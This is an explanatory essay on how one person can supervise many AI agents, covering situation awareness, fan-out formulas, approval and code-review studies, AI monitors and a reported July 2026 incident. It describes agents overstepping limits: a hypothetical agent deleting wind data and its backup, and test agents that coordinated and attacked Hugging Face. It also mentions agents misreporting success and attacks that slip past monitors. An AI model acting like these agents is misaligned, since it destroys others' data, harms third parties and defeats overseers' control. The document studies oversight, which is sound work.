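Suppose an engineer at the drone company has eight agents improving the route-planning software. Each takes an action every 20 seconds, so together they take 24 a minute. If she needs ten seconds to read and understand an action, one minute of their work takes her four minutes to check, and after an hour she is 45 minutes behind.

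### What the engineer would need to know

One agent's task is to make the planner ignore wind readings more than ten minutes old. While testing its change, the agent finds that some stored readings make a test fail, and deletes those readings.

| Level | What she needs to know | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which actions the agent has taken | It deleted 4,000 wind readings |
| 2 | Whether they fall within the task she gave it | They do not, and the readings were the main record of last winter's winds |
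| 3 | What it will do next, and whether she can prevent or undo it | It is about to delete the same readings from the backup |

Designers can easily supply the information for Level 1 situation awareness (perception), because software can log every action, but finding time to read the log is difficult. Level 2 (comprehension) takes more than reading, since a command to delete data looks the same whether or not the data matter. An engineer has to compare the command with what she asked for, and she may never have thought to mention the old readings she wanted to keep. Level 3 (projection) is hard because the agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. It can show her a plan in advance, but it may depart from it when something unexpected happens.

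### How many agents can one person handle?

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can manage the *fan-out*. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person then needs to bring it back up. The formula is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If each agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs two minutes of the engineer's attention, she can attend to ten others while it works. She can therefore handle 20/2 + 1 = 11 agents.

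This assumes that she turns to each agent as soon as it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected the formula for waiting. A vehicle may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another one, or it may wait because the operator has lost SA and doesn't realise that it needs help. (It also waits while the operator works out what to do, but interaction time already includes that.) The corrected formula is

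fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

With three minutes of waiting, the engineer can handle only 20/(2 + 3) + 1 = 5 agents.

The correction is easiest to justify for lost situation awareness, because the minutes lost use up the supervisor's time without helping any agent. When an agent waits in a queue, the supervisor is busy with another agent, and the formula already counts that work as interaction time. Adding queue time can therefore count the same minutes twice and make the estimate too low.

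In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, lost SA caused more waiting than queues did. Twelve people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on an attack mission. Lost SA caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including waiting lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software supported the operator. The drop was 36% even when the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another version predicted busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. People struggled with it because they kept adjusting the schedule and overlooked drones that needed them.

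Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also counted SA as lost whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, which would include operators who had noticed the problem and were still thinking.

Several of the formula's assumptions fail for software agents. It treats interaction time as fixed, but the longer an agent runs, the more work there is to review. If every ten minutes of work takes one minute to review, an agent that runs for an hour needs six minutes of attention. The fan-out is then 60/6 + 1 = 11, the same as for 20-minute runs. With a fixed interaction time of two minutes, the fan-out would be 31. Longer runs therefore don't let the engineer supervise more agents unless review also becomes quicker.

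Cummings and Mitchell also assumed that the vehicles were alike and independent. Agents working on the same software affect one another, so if one deletes readings that the other seven use, all eight may need their supervisor at once. Neglect time is also hard to observe, because an agent that has misunderstood its task can keep working and report success. The harm from waiting varies too, since an agent that has stopped to ask a question loses only time, while one deleting the wrong data may do more damage every minute. The figures of 11 and 5 show how much unnoticed problems can reduce a supervisor's capacity, but a company should not use them to decide how many supervisors to employ.

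### How people supervise coding agents

Most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from programming. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. By default, users then had to approve each action, which kept them in the loop. New users turned off all approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used the agent about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that people move from approving actions to watching and stepping in, which puts them on the loop.

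That is plausible, but counting interruptions doesn't measure how much users knew about what the agent was doing. People who no longer approve each step can object only by interrupting, so interruptions might rise even if nobody watched more closely. Of the interruptions, 32% were to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. People were also less involved in harder work on Anthropic's wider service for software developers, where 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex.

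People asked to approve each action rarely refuse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accepted 97% of requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, so this figure alone does not show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

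The result supports the case for an automated check that Anthropic was promoting as a replacement for most approvals. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. But other research describes similar behaviour. One participant in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that the autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more by person than by activity. How closely a team supervises its agents may therefore depend more on who is supervising than on what the agents are doing.

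Developers also supervise agents by reviewing finished code. A colleague normally checks each proposed change before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, both output per developer and the number of changes each reviewer had to handle had doubled.

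| Measure | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | About 39% | About 21% |

Reviewers wrote about as many comments as before but approved twice as many changes without comment. The typical change also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so a reviewer who read everything would have read roughly three and a half times as much code.

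The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues took this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warned that this measure misses many kinds of defect. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI, and its developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the effect could differ elsewhere. The study did not measure what reviewers understood, and someone can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. Still, about a third of the changes had no human reviewer, and AI had written about 90% of all changes, so the developer listed as the author may not have known the code well either. That may only become a problem when something breaks and someone has to understand the code quickly.

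*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and other large organisations, and found that people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically lower for changes with signs of AI, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among highly automated contributors, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate was below 30%. People had reviewed only about half of this group's changes in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so the agents cannot explain all of the difference.

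### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At ten seconds an item, one person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read them all.

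OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the start of the attack to 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. A security alert at OpenAI led to an investigation on 19 July. The company connected the attack to its own agents the next day, nine days after the attack began and about a week after its main phase.

Reading time alone does not explain the delay. Two people on duty day and night could have kept up with the messages as they appeared. But they would have had to know the messages existed, and OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. It had also launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so the messages came from a small fraction of the agents to be monitored.

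OpenAI's account also points to a failure of team situation awareness. One of its teams saw early signs in late May, but the leaders handling a related security incident on 5 July did not know what those signs meant. As Dekker warned, investigators can always find overlooked signs afterwards, but in this case there is evidence that somebody noticed them before the attack.

Investigators had trouble understanding the events even afterward. METR received more than a thousand extremely long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

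### Oversight from an outer loop

The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter of their report on human-AI teaming, considered military AI that works too fast, or with too much data, for people to manage manually. The committee wrote that nobody should expect people on the loop to monitor such operations or intervene before errors occur. People may still be able to switch the automation off or change its behaviour in an "outer control loop".

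In the inner loop, an agent acts, sees the result and acts again within seconds. In the outer loop, a person examines the results over hours or days and changes the agents' instructions, permissions or number. The engineer may be too late to save the wind readings, but she can take away the agents' permission to delete data before another agent deletes more.

She needs a different kind of SA for this work. At Level 1 she needs to know how many actions of each type the agents took this week, and at Level 2 whether more of them are falling outside the assigned tasks. At Level 3 she has to predict how a new restriction will affect the agents' work. She can do all this without reading most of their individual actions, much as an analyst in the systemic layer described by Gaube and colleagues works from aggregate data.

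The committee's position is a judgement, not an experimental result, but it is hard to dispute where agents act faster than people can respond. Adopting it also means accepting some errors, which is reasonable only if the company can tolerate or reverse them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* suggests giving agents checkpoints and ways to undo their actions, so that developers don't have to catch every problem beforehand. Actions that can't be undone need a safeguard that works before they happen, because if the agent has deleted both the readings and their backup, correcting its permissions the next day won't restore them.

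### What the supervisor would still know

Summaries and alarms reduce the amount of reading. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand proposed code changes or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. With summaries, the engineer would still know roughly what each agent had done, but her understanding would depend on what the summaries left out. An agent that mistook the wind readings for test data might report that it had "removed outdated test data". A separate program that summarised the log would be less likely to repeat the mistake, and might report that the agent had "deleted 4,000 readings from the live database".

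An alarm for large deletions would also have caught the problem, if somebody had thought to set one. When no alarm sounds, the engineer knows only that none of the events on her alarm list has happened. She could also watch the agents' reasoning, but *Let the Agent Do It?* found that this helps only when people can keep up with it and understand it.

Another response is to have agents ask for approval only when an action could have serious consequences. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes agents that ask before every action, once for a whole plan, or only when an action would reach outside a sandbox, an isolated area that limits the harm from mistakes. In Anthropic's February study, 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, the engineer's eight agents would ask her about one action every five minutes, leaving her time to find out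 what the readings were before allowing the deletion.

The engineer would know those actions well but might know little about the steps between them. Steps that look harmless one at a time can also add up to something she would have refused. For example, an agent might copy customers' addresses into a folder and later publish the folder. Approving whole plans could help. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single actions. But people can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't show that they spot dangers better. *Hedwig* (2026) reports that developers want more control over some work than over other work. The engineer might approve every action that touches the live database and let an agent that writes documentation work alone.

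Running fewer agents, or slowing them down, preserves the most SA. At ten seconds an action, the engineer can keep up with two agents if she does nothing else. Cummings and Mitchell cite evidence that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time, which leaves her with one. She would know what that agent had done and could judge whether it was keeping to its task. But the company would lose most of the output and, given the automation conundrum, she might stop paying attention even to a single reliable agent. A version that loses less output makes each agent wait until she has reviewed its last task before it starts another, so that unread work can't pile up.

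AI monitors can check every action as it happens. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so also requiring their approval would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic did not report how often the check blocked safe commands in this test. A monitor that blocks too many safe commands would slow the work and encourage people to switch it off. In a separate test with attacks designed to get past the check, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

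An engineer who relies on a monitor knows which actions it blocked, but she knows only that it allowed the rest. She therefore has to supervise the monitor too, which requires knowing what information it receives and what it tends to miss. She can test it with planted commands and read a random sample of the actions it allowed. Reading sixty actions would take her ten minutes. If she found nothing wrong, up to about 5% of the allowed actions could still be outside the agents' tasks, so a small sample can reveal common faults but will usually miss a rare one.

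Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer who has left routine checks to a monitor for months would have to do the hardest reviews with little recent practice, like the plant operators Bainbridge described, who had to take over in emergencies.
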